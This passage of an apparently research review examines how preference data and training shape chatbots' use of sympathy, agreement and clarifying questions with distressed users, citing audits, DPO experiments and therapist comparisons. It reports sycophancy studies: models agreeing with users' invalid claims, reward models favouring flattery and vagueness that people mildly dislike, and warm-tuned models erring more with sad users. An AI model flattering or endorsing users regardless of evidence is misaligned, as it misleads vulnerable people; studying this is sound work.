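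Differences in length could explain part of the measured gap, but GPT-4o's mistakes may have shrunk it. GPT-4o agreed with trained annotators at least 83% of the time, and at exactly 83% accuracy, a true gap of nearly 8 points would look like 5. The category also covers more than feelings, because it includes validating the user's perspective.

The framing result gives more evidence about how raters respond to questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user wrote that they had a "psycho girlfriend". GPT-5 replied that this sounded stressful and asked what had been happening, which counted as not accepting the framing. If raters strongly disliked such questions, preferred replies should accept the user's framing more often than rejected ones, and they didn't. But a blunt correction also counts as not accepting the framing, so raters could dislike questions without it showing in this result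 if they also liked corrections.

### Agreement with what the user claims

Agreeing with someone is a fault only if they are wrong or the evidence is unclear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore recorded both whether each user's claim was valid and how far the reply agreed with it. They used a language model to rate replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this scale to HH-RLHF, to votes from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and to Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies.

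| Data set | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

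The margin was often largest where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the figures were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3, so it was the Arena voters who rewarded unwarranted agreement. For contested claims about morals or relationships, they were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3. If the user with the new job wrote that their friends were being selfish, that claim would probably count as contested. Some of these figures could be quite imprecise, because a category needed only just over 100 pairs to be reported, and the margin of error at that size is about 14 points.

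The scale ranks clarifying questions third from the bottom, just below neutral. The margin therefore grew whenever a validating reply beat either a clarifying question or an outright challenge, and the overall figure doesn't show how much each contributed. This ranking makes sense for measuring agreement, but it puts "How did they find out?" below a bland reply that doesn't ask for any information.

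Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the data sets differ partly because their raters had different tasks. An Arena voter may just pick the reply they like, while the Community Alignment project was designed to study differences in values. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. So we can't assume that raters favour agreement more or less when a conversation is serious.

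### Features that nobody chose in advance

Both audits could find only the behaviours they set out to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a method that doesn't require choosing behaviours in advance. For each pair of replies, it converts both into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. This limit makes the features capture the few ways in which replies in that data set usually differ.

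The features have no names at this point, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the replies, such as "asks a follow-up question". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the team drops the description if the labels don't match the feature. A regression then estimates how each feature affects a reply's chance of winning, adjusting for the difference in length.

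The results below are differences in win rate. A value of +7 means that the reply with more of the feature wins about 53.5% of the time and the other reply wins 46.5%. The Reddit data consist of pairs of comments with very different numbers of upvotes.

| Data set | Questions | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions: +7 | Affirmation or good wishes: 0 |
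| PRISM | Follow-up question: −5 | Generic emotional support instead of actionable advice: +7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Immediate answer without clarifying questions: −3 | No such feature |
| Community Alignment | No such feature | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being: −5 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification: +31; no follow-up questions: −9 | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance: +10 |

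PRISM comes closest to what the worry about preference training predicts, since its participants tended to prefer replies that gave emotional support and to mark down replies that asked questions. However, ten of its 23 features had no statistically significant relationship with preference, so effects of this size may be partly noise. Emotional support was also compared with advice, not with questions. And many PRISM conversations were about controversial subjects, where a follow-up question can be a way to avoid answering. Participants disliked replies that declined to give an opinion (−14), and some may have marked down questions for the same reason.

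In HH-RLHF, the kind of question seems to matter. Replies did better when they avoided a generic "tell me more" (+4) and when they asked the user why (+4). Replies that combined targeted clarifying questions with concrete suggestions and resources gained 6, and even a stock closing question such as "Anything else?" gained 8. The raters may have objected mainly to vague questions and to questions that replaced an answer. The Reddit results fit this explanation, because direct advice did very well but comments without a follow-up question did worse. Some of the smaller effects may again be noise, and the features explain HH-RLHF poorly. They achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 77% for PRISM.

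Chatbot Arena shows no clear preference for or against asking clarifying questions. Responses that answered immediately lost 3 points, and those that first asked clarifying questions or added caveats lost 4.

Community Alignment has no feature for asking questions, probably because its replies rarely differed in that way. One model wrote all four replies to each message, with instructions to express diverse values, so the replies varied more in content than in manner. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a data set can measure from those its raters express, and Community Alignment probably can't measure a preference about questions.

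Emotional content may have scored low in Community Alignment only because it was irrelevant to the user's request. Replies that mentioned sustainability lost 34 points, which Movva and colleagues trace to answers that brought it up when users had asked about formal outfits or building a website. Advice about mental well-being could be equally irrelevant, so its low score is weak evidence about what people prefer when they write because they are sad.

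### What people say they want and what they reward

Adjusting for length leaves out something that matters for questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM replies that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100. It compared replies to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each one. The table shows how many points a reply gained for each standard deviation increase in a feature.

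| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | 0.09 |
| Refusals and reminders of being an AI | −2.14 |

The typical reply was 57 words long. A reply that consisted only of the question "How did they find out?" would have five words, and its length would put it at a large disadvantage, whatever raters thought of questions. Movva and colleagues' estimates exclude this disadvantage because they compare replies as if they were equally long, but it remains when a developer trains on the raw choices.

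The validation phrases gave replies almost no advantage with raters. This is some evidence against the idea that raters favour stock warmth, but the list included phrases such as "great question", "I completely understand" and "thank you for sharing", not expressions of sorrow or concern. Adjusting for which model wrote the reply would also hide part of any preference for warmer models. So the result doesn't contradict the gain for generic emotional support in the same data, which was for a reply's whole approach rather than for particular phrases.

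Before their conversations, participants said how important they considered qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Chen and colleagues matched seven of these qualities with measurable features of the text, such as informational density for factuality. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward its matching feature more, but they gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality.

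The seven qualities did not include empathy or understanding, so the study can't show whether the same is true of them. Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. Asking users whether they want to be asked a few questions before getting advice might therefore reveal more than asking whether they value empathy.

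### What models can make of these choices

Training could still amplify small leanings like these. In HH-RLHF, direct advice wins over clarifying questions 53.5% of the time. At the theoretical optimum with beta at 0.1, a model that began evenly split between the two would give direct advice about 80% of the time, though trained models often miss that optimum.

A reward model can also overgeneralise from reasonable choices. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about agreement. If most users in a data set are right, raters will properly reward agreement, but the model may learn to agree with everyone. They also found signs that the rubrics given to AI judges can add to the pressure to agree.

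*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested how far reward models exaggerate such patterns. It used pairs of replies in which one had more of a single feature (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness). Reward models chose the reply with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. On average, the five features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a clear positive one with a strong reward model's choices (0.36), so a reward model can favour something that people mildly dislike. The paper didn't test sympathy or question-asking, so we don't know whether reward models exaggerate those too.

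Preference data may not be the main source of a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, even where the data favours agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to agreeing with the user's opinions, then measured how strongly the training texts triggered it. Chosen replies triggered it more than rejected ones in all three families. But the examples for supervised fine-tuning triggered it about as much as the preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

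On three tests of sycophancy, including ELEPHANT, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. This weakens the case against preference training, at least for sycophancy. However, Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data came from other chatbots that had already gone through preference training. The study therefore can't rule out that raters' leanings entered through that data.

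### How few of the messages come from people in distress

None of these audits examines upset users separately. Cheng and colleagues' 1,445 requests come closest, but someone asking how to make friends or whether to change careers may not be distressed. About 61% of the PRISM conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed were explicitly about values or controversial topics. In HH-RLHF, only about one reply in twenty validated the user, which suggests that few of the messages called for validation. Community Alignment's features include luxury, food and outdoor activities.

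The dislike of clarifying questions in such data may come mostly from people who wanted a recipe or a travel plan. A model could still learn to avoid such questions with someone whose friends are upset with them, because a reward model trained on both kinds of message has few examples from which to learn the difference. Or raters might welcome clarifying questions in reply to sad messages, even if such questions would annoy them elsewhere.

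Researchers could check this by selecting messages from people in distress and recording which reply asked more questions and which expressed more sympathy. Movva and colleagues already used a language model to make such judgments about 10,000 pairs in each data set, including which reply answered without a clarifying question. Finding enough suitable messages would be difficult. To detect a win rate of 53.5% reliably, a study would need about 1,600 pairs in which only one reply asks a question. If a quarter of pairs differ in this way, the study would need about 6,400 pairs from distressed users, more than four times as many as Cheng and colleagues found for advice of every kind.

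## Training experiments: what optimisation does to caring statements and questions

Training experiments show what a model does learn, while audits of preference data show what it could learn from raters. Some experiments test for side effects of ordinary preference training. Others change the reward, either to favour warmth or to score a question by what it leads to.

### Questions and acknowledgments before and after DPO

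Some of the most direct evidence is an early result from Shaikh and colleagues. They took 100 of the crowdworkers' emotional-support conversations and cut each to 22 messages. For each message the human supporter had written, they gave a model the conversation up to that point, told it to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. The conversation then continued with the supporter's original message instead of the model's, so every model faced the same situations but none saw an answer to its own question.

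GPT-4 sorted the messages by grounding act. A follow-up question asks for more about what the person said, and a clarifying question checks what they meant. An acknowledgment, such as "I see", only signals understanding. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of its messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It gave acknowledgments in 1% of its messages, compared with 13% of theirs, and never asked a clarifying question.

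An OpenAI model trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions about as often as the humans did (29%), while GPT-4 asked them in only 12% of its messages. That fits the worry about preference training, but these models differ in many ways and OpenAI doesn't release the versions in between. Shaikh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations and then applied DPO with preferences from UltraFeedback. At each stage they saved ten copies of the model and ran each copy through the same support conversations.

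The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how often the model made the same move as the human supporters at the same point, beyond what chance would produce. Here, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Two counsellors who independently continued the same conversations reached only 36 for follow-up questions. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on the model's agreement with the supporters. As DPO went on, agreement fell for follow-up questions (a correlation of −0.70 with the amount of training), clarifying questions (−0.78) and acknowledgments (−0.89).

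These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far it fell. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the DPO model and gives 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Human supporters | Fine-tuned model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% (±3.1) | 16.0% (±2.7) |
| Acknowledgments | 12.9% | 12.1% (±3.4) | 19.1% (±4.1) |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% (±0.5) | 0.9% (±0.8) |
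| Agreement on follow-up questions | – | 18.5 (±7.7) | 15.3 (±8.0) |
| Agreement on acknowledgments | – | 26.9 (±9.6) | 19.3 (±7.7) |

After DPO, the model asked fewer follow-up questions and signalled understanding more often, which fits the worry about preference training. However, the ranges for follow-up questions overlap. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the 4-point drop in questions would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and the rise in acknowledgments about 1% of the time. Comparing the replies turn by turn would be more sensitive, since both models answered the same messages. The figures also come from a single training run, and DPO started from the fine-tuned copy that agreed best with the humans, which may exaggerate the later fall in agreement.

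By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 45% of the fine-tuned model's follow-up questions came at a point where the human supporter also asked one, and the share was almost identical after DPO. So DPO seems to have made the model ask questions less often without making their timing worse.

More acknowledgments don't necessarily mean more sympathy. "I see" counts as an acknowledgment but expresses no warmth, and the scheme has no category for emotional reactions. A reply that acknowledges the user and then gives advice shouldn't count as one, because an acknowledgment must have no other purpose. The DPO model may have become more caring, or it may just have written more messages like "I understand".

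The team also read 160 turns where the human supporter had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 hadn't. GPT-3.5 most often left out an empathetic acknowledgment (44%), followed by a question seeking more information (27%). In such cases it tended to go straight to suggestions. This suggests that it was giving advice in place of both acknowledgments and questions, which is a different fault from offering too much sympathy.

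### What the preference labels favoured

Shaikh and colleagues looked in the training data for an explanation. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. If the two replies in a pair contained questions independently of each other, then in pairs where only one reply had a question, that reply won about 42% of the time. (The paper also gives 18.35% as the rate for the whole data set, which can't be right if it has as many preferred replies as rejected ones.)

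These labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so they reflect an AI judge's preferences. The count includes any question, even a closing "Does that help?", and covers every subject in the data, so we can't infer from it whether GPT-4 disliked good questions to people in distress. The replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways.

To check the effect of human preferences, the team tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human judgments, including the HH-RLHF dataset. Follow-up questions fell from 15.2% of messages after fine-tuning to 11.2% with DPO and 12.1% with PPO, the algorithm commonly used in RLHF. Acknowledgments didn't rise this time, going from 16.7% to 16.1% with DPO and 14.1% with PPO. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates.

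The fall in follow-up questions is the more consistent finding across both sets of models, and the evidence that caring statements replaced them is weak. The paper's broader conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts doesn't fit every model. The three acts together rose from 33% to 36% of the Mistral model's messages, but fell from 34% to 29% of the Llama model's with DPO.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since changed their data and methods. Researchers could repeat the test on any current open model that has both fine-tuned and preference-trained versions. They would need to add codes for sympathy and advice, which this scheme lacks, and allow more than one code per message.

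### Telling a model to ask questions

Instructing a model to ask questions can make it ask them more often than people do. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when something was ambiguous, use follow-up questions to continue the conversation, and acknowledge what the person said, but warned it not to overuse these moves. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, one and a half times the human rate.

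Agreement with the human supporters on follow-up questions rose from 12 to 26. The paper calls the gains in agreement minimal even though this figure doubled, and the published rates support that judgement. They imply that the model now asked something at about 64% of the points where the human did, up from 18%. But 58% of its questions came where the human hadn't asked one, compared with 53% before. The model matched the human's timing more often mainly because it asked many more questions. For clarifying questions, agreement was no better than chance.

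Some of the extra questions may have been good ones, since two counsellors also often choose different moments to ask. But users would soon notice a chatbot that asks something in nearly every other message, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that constant questions could be irritating.

### Training a model to be warm

Instructions to an AI judge can also change a model, because the judge's scores become the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately on each rubric.

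After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The paper's headline figure is this gap, 2.95 percentage points before rounding. Models trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately with 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. But the 2.95-point gap had grown from 1.66 points halfway through training and might have grown further with more steps. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points.

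The wording of the rubrics probably explains much of this. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and marked down those that challenged the user's position. A different rubric could define support as finding out what the person needs. The researchers also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can make a model too agreeable, but not how often this happens in practice.

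It also measured endorsement, not sympathy, although a warmer model might find it harder to keep the two apart.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Because the training involved no preference judgments, the experiment can't show that raters make models warm, but it does show what else can change when a model becomes warmer.

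The warm models had a higher error rate than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 6.8 points for questions with no personal context, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. The warm models mostly did as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

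Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the mistakes. The team trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same conversations, and their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Prompting models to be warm also increased errors, though the increases were smaller and less consistent.

Sad users, who matter most for this question, got the least reliable answers. But a model could answer these test questions correctly without learning more about the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether warm models ask fewer questions. A model that accepts a sad person's factual mistake may also accept their explanation of why their friends are upset, but that needs a separate test.

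### Crediting a question for what it leads to

If raters undervalue questions because the benefit comes later, developers could wait to see whether a question helps before assigning the reward. Zhang and colleagues did this for ambiguous factual questions. They simulated one user for each answer that human annotators had accepted. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. A clarifying question ranked higher if more of the simulated users got the answer they wanted.

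For comparison, the team had an existing reward model rank the same candidate questions without seeing what followed each one. It had been trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies. The table shows how well the resulting systems recovered the users' expected answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the clarifying questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ranked (fine-tuning only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
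| By a reward model that saw only the question | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| By whether the next answer was right | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The candidate questions were the same for both kinds of ranking, so the difference comes from judging them later. This is good evidence that a judge of single replies has trouble telling a useful question from a useless one. It doesn't show that such a judge prefers sympathy to questions, because the candidates didn't include sympathetic replies.

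These systems asked a question every time, even though 788 of the 1,960 test questions had only one answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask or answer directly. Training favoured the direct answer when both did equally well, which discouraged needless questions. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 for always asking and 23.4 for asking at random at the same rate.

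That version was somewhat better than chance at identifying when it could already answer correctly (62% against 55%), but hardly better than chance at identifying questions that people had labelled ambiguous (54% against 52%). Judging questions by their results taught the models what to ask much better than when to ask.

Andukuri and colleagues used a reward that could handle more open-ended requests, such as advice on finding a job. GPT-4 read a description of an invented user and wrote an ideal answer. A smaller model, which couldn't see the description, questioned a simulated version of that user. From every ten conversations, the team kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the smaller model on the questions in it. After two rounds, the model's final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

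Part of that improvement might have come from questions that would improve the answer for any user. To check, the researchers replaced the user's replies with those of a different invented person. The ideal answers became much less probable, so the model was using facts about the individual. However, the reward did not penalise asking questions, and the researchers varied the number of turns at random, which gave the model little chance to learn when to stop. They had to train it on final answers as well, because otherwise it could have ended up always asking.

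Wu and colleagues scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. They rated the conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal and how interactive it was, then subtracted a penalty for the amount of text to account for the user's time. They tested the trained models on writing, coding and mathematics tasks against a model that had only been told to ask questions. On average, the trained models did 18.5% better on measures of the finished work, and their conversations were 13.3% more efficient.

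They also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Compared with assistants trained in the usual way, the new one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. If most of its questions had been a waste of time, people would probably have taken longer. But the average doesn't rule out needless questions, because one very useful question could save enough time to make up for several poor ones.

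In all three projects, the researchers could check the result against an accepted answer, an ideal answer or a finished piece of work. No such reference exists for a conversation about friends who are upset, so a developer has to decide what a good outcome would be.

### Rewarding how the user feels

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model using a simulated user's mood as the reward. A language model played the user, who had a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score was the reward. In principle this could encourage questions, since a model that uncovers the hidden intention can respond to it.

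Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 in a version that wrote out its reasoning privately before each reply. A version that replied directly reached 61.7, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you".

Rewarding a model only at the end of a conversation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to explore. Even a model that drifted towards stock reassurance scored more than four times as high as the untrained one. Some of this gain may come from learning to please one simulator, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the main test. The scores also don't show how often either version asked a question, and the reward didn't penalise asking, apart from a limit of ten turns per conversation.

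Real users could also feel better at the end of a conversation that didn't help them. For example, they might leave happy with a plan for regular lunches while their friends are still waiting for an apology. Measuring their mood several days later might reveal the mistake, but doing the same with a simulated user would require a realistic account of how the friends reacted.

Two other emotional support projects score the supporter's choices instead of the user's mood. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) began with 100 conversations and simulated what would follow if the supporter tried different strategies at each turn. An AI judge scored the simulated replies, and the scores of later replies counted towards the strategies chosen earlier. The team then used DPO to train models to prefer strategies that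 had led to high scores over those that had led to low ones.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this preference training made three small models choose strategies more accurately and rely less on a few of them. But the preferred replies were about 27% longer than the rejected ones, so the models may also have learned to write more. Zhao and colleagues had evaluators compare 100 of the pairs. The evaluators rated the preferred reply better on strategy in 61% of pairs and worse in 15%. The gap was smaller on empathy (46% to 33%), and the remaining pairs were tied.

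Zou and colleagues developed this approach further by passing credit back through every stretch of a simulated conversation. On the support conversations that Shaikh and colleagues also used, their model chose the same strategy as the human supporter 65% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. Asking a question is only one of the possible strategies, so overall accuracy could improve without the model getting better at choosing when to ask. Neither reward directly penalised needless questions, so a needless question would lower the strategy score only if a judge noticed it and marked it down.

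The way researchers select preference pairs can also discourage questions. In *DecoupledESC* (2025), the filter's example of a reply lacking empathy is a model asking "What did you do today?" after the user says they can't take it any more. That question ignores what the user said, so it should be the losing reply. But the filter also rejects preferred replies that start problem-solving before responding to the user's emotions. A judge applying this rule might reject "How did they find out?" on its own but accept it after a kind sentence. The filter also excludes generic or templated language, so it doesn't encourage stock sympathy.

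### When models already ask too much

Recent work on motivational interviewing (MI) suggests that chatbots may not always need to ask more questions. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had models counsel simulated clients and used an automatic classifier to label what the models said. GPT-4o with a basic MI prompt asked between three and four questions for every reflection, a slightly worse ratio than in poor human sessions.

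The team trained a small model to write a counsellor's private reasoning, including what the client might be thinking and which motivational interviewing technique to use. GPT-4o was then given that reasoning and wrote the reply to the client. The small model first learned from reasoning that a language model had reconstructed from real counsellors' replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for covering the required points, matching the reconstructed reasoning and being coherent.

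| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Complex share of reflections | Open share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic MI prompt | 0.28 | 19% | 92% |
| With the small model, after fine-tuning | 1.11 | 74% | 82% |
| With the small model, after reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 63% | 72% |
| High-quality human sessions | 1.28 | 51% | 52% |
| Low-quality human sessions | 0.34 | 14% | 16% |

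Fine-tuning on counsellors' examples produced almost all the improvement in the ratio, and reinforcement learning added little. The share of simulated clients who became motivated to change rose from 32% with the basic prompt to 47% with the fully trained system. These codes are approximate because the classifier was right only a little over 70% of the time.

GPT-4o's habit of asking so many questions may come partly from the prompt, since MI recommends open questions and a model can over-apply that advice. GPT-3.5 did much the same when Shaikh and colleagues prompted it to ask more. The training corrected this by making reflections more common, without explicitly penalising questions. Yang and colleagues' trained system came close to the human ratio of reflections to questions, but when GPT-4o rated whole sessions, it gave the system 3.1 out of 5 for empathy and the high-quality human sessions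 4.2. This gap is another reason not to treat the ratio as a goal in itself.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested a way to reward fewer, more useful questions in software engineering. They removed details from bug reports, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 44% to 24%. They then trained a small model to ask for the missing information before the agent started work. The reward was higher for questions about information that tends to matter for the repair and that the person reporting the bug could realistically provide. It also discouraged repetition. The agent solved 37% of the problems with either the small model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

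Vijayvargiya and colleagues contrast "Can you provide more details?", which anyone can answer but gives the agent little guidance, with technical questions that most users couldn't answer. Questions in emotional support can have the same problems. "Do you want to tell me more about that?" is easy to answer but may uncover nothing, while the user may not know the answer to "Why are your friends really upset?" A reward for emotional support could score questions on whether the user can answer them and how useful the answers would be, but someone would first have to establish which facts matter, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did by removing different details from the fault reports.

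Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, propose a score that directly penalises needless questions. A conversation earns 1 point if the assistant identifies what a simulated user meant, with deductions for how much the assistant writes and for questions that don't help or that come after the meaning is already clear. The researchers built the score as a test, but developers could use a similar one as a training reward. Models with similar success rates differed considerably in how efficiently they identified the meaning and in whether they stopped asking at the right time.

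To calculate the score, Ta and colleagues need a complete list of what the user might mean and which facts would distinguish the possibilities. They can write one for an ambiguous factual question or a shopping request. But the list could never be complete for someone whose friends are upset, and a question that seemed irrelevant might uncover an explanation nobody had thought of. Penalising questions outside the list would teach the model not to ask them.

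## What chatbots say beside what counsellors say

Most of the training experiments used small open models, whereas people mostly take their troubles to commercial chatbots. Only the developers have the intermediate versions of these chatbots, but anyone can send chatbots and counsellors the same client messages and code both sets of replies. The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. In 2024, chatbots with no counselling instructions asked about half as many questions as therapists, while in 2026, models told to act as clinicians asked questions more than twice as often as human clinicians.

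### Chatbots and therapists answering the same messages

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two fictional scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, the client is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, the client describes depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. On 1 May 2024 they sent the messages to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Pi, Replika, Character.ai and Chai. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to the same messages as if texting a real client.

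The therapists also read and discussed the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, three of the seven chatbots. The paper's summary mentions only these three, but its averages give whole-number totals only if they cover all seven. The averages show how often each kind of remark appeared across both scenarios.

| Kind of remark | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for specific details | 6.6 | 3.4 |
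| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Teaching | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for sympathy and naming emotions. The ratio of questions to suggestions was 2.2 to 1 for therapists and 1 to 2.2 for chatbots, so these chatbots mainly gave advice where therapists would have asked a question. The chatbots' extra reassurance better fits the concern that training rewards sounding caring, but it was much less common than advice.

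The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words as the counsellors. This gave them more room for suggestions and reassurance, but also for questions, so length can't explain why they asked so few.

The therapists liked the chatbots' validation, and the therapists in Wang and Keedy's comparison similarly rated AI answers more supportive than their colleagues' written ones. But one pointed out that Pi gave opinions on the relationship without information on whether the couple had met last week or three years ago. Pi also called it unfortunate that the girlfriend had reacted with "anger and threats" and told the client they deserved someone supportive, which another therapist thought might be unfair to her. Pi had endorsed the client's side with little information about the quarrel, and a chatbot might do the same if the user with the new job called their friends selfish.

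The client's messages were fixed, so questions went unanswered, and the study can't show whether the therapists' questions would have led to better advice. Most of the therapists believed that therapy should consist of inquiry rather than advice, so they would naturally ask more questions. Someone who opens ChatGPT for a suggestion may want something different.

### Which early findings held up

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in now outdated models in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 a short instruction to act as a therapist, used a language model to label the replies, and compared them with human motivational interviewing (MI) sessions that experts had judged to be of high or low quality.

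All four models offered to solve problems more often than the average human therapist, by 8.5 to 31.9 percentage points. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the smaller Llama asked about the client's experiences less often, by 14.2, 12.9 and 3.2 points. Both habits were more typical of the low-quality human sessions. But the models also reflected clients' needs and strengths more than even the high-quality therapists did. These figures are approximate, because the model used to label the remarks scored only 58% on a combined measure of accuracy across the 13 kinds of therapist remark.

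Scholich and colleagues' results confirm that chatbots available in May 2024 gave more advice and asked fewer questions than counsellors. More recent studies that give models detailed counselling instructions often find that the models ask more questions than counsellors.

### Models with orders to act as clinicians

In *Move by Move* (2026), Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) and GLM 5.2 (2026). The team, mostly from the digital health company Sword Health, worked with psychologists to define ten therapeutic "moves", such as asking for information or planning an action. They gave the models transcripts of real sessions, mainly of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. At each point in a transcript, a model wrote the clinician's next turn. In a separate test, the models led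 whole sessions with simulated patients.

The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human clinicians | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting, validating or summarising | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpreting | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
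| Planning an action | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

The models now gave only slightly more advice than the clinicians, at least as measured by planning, and they asked far more questions. Their instructions probably explain much of this. The instructions limited each turn to two sentences and one task, which could be asking, reflecting or proposing a focus. They also included the line "A single question with no preamble is a valid turn" and a direction to dig into specifics. A model that might otherwise have written "That sounds painful. How did they find out?" had to choose between the sympathy and the question.

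Asking more questions didn't always lead to better exploration. Baldo and colleagues describe many cases in which the patient had given enough detail to move on and the human clinician turned to something practical, but the model kept asking about the same topic. For the user with the new job, that would be like asking a third question about the boss's announcement when the user is ready to plan an apology.

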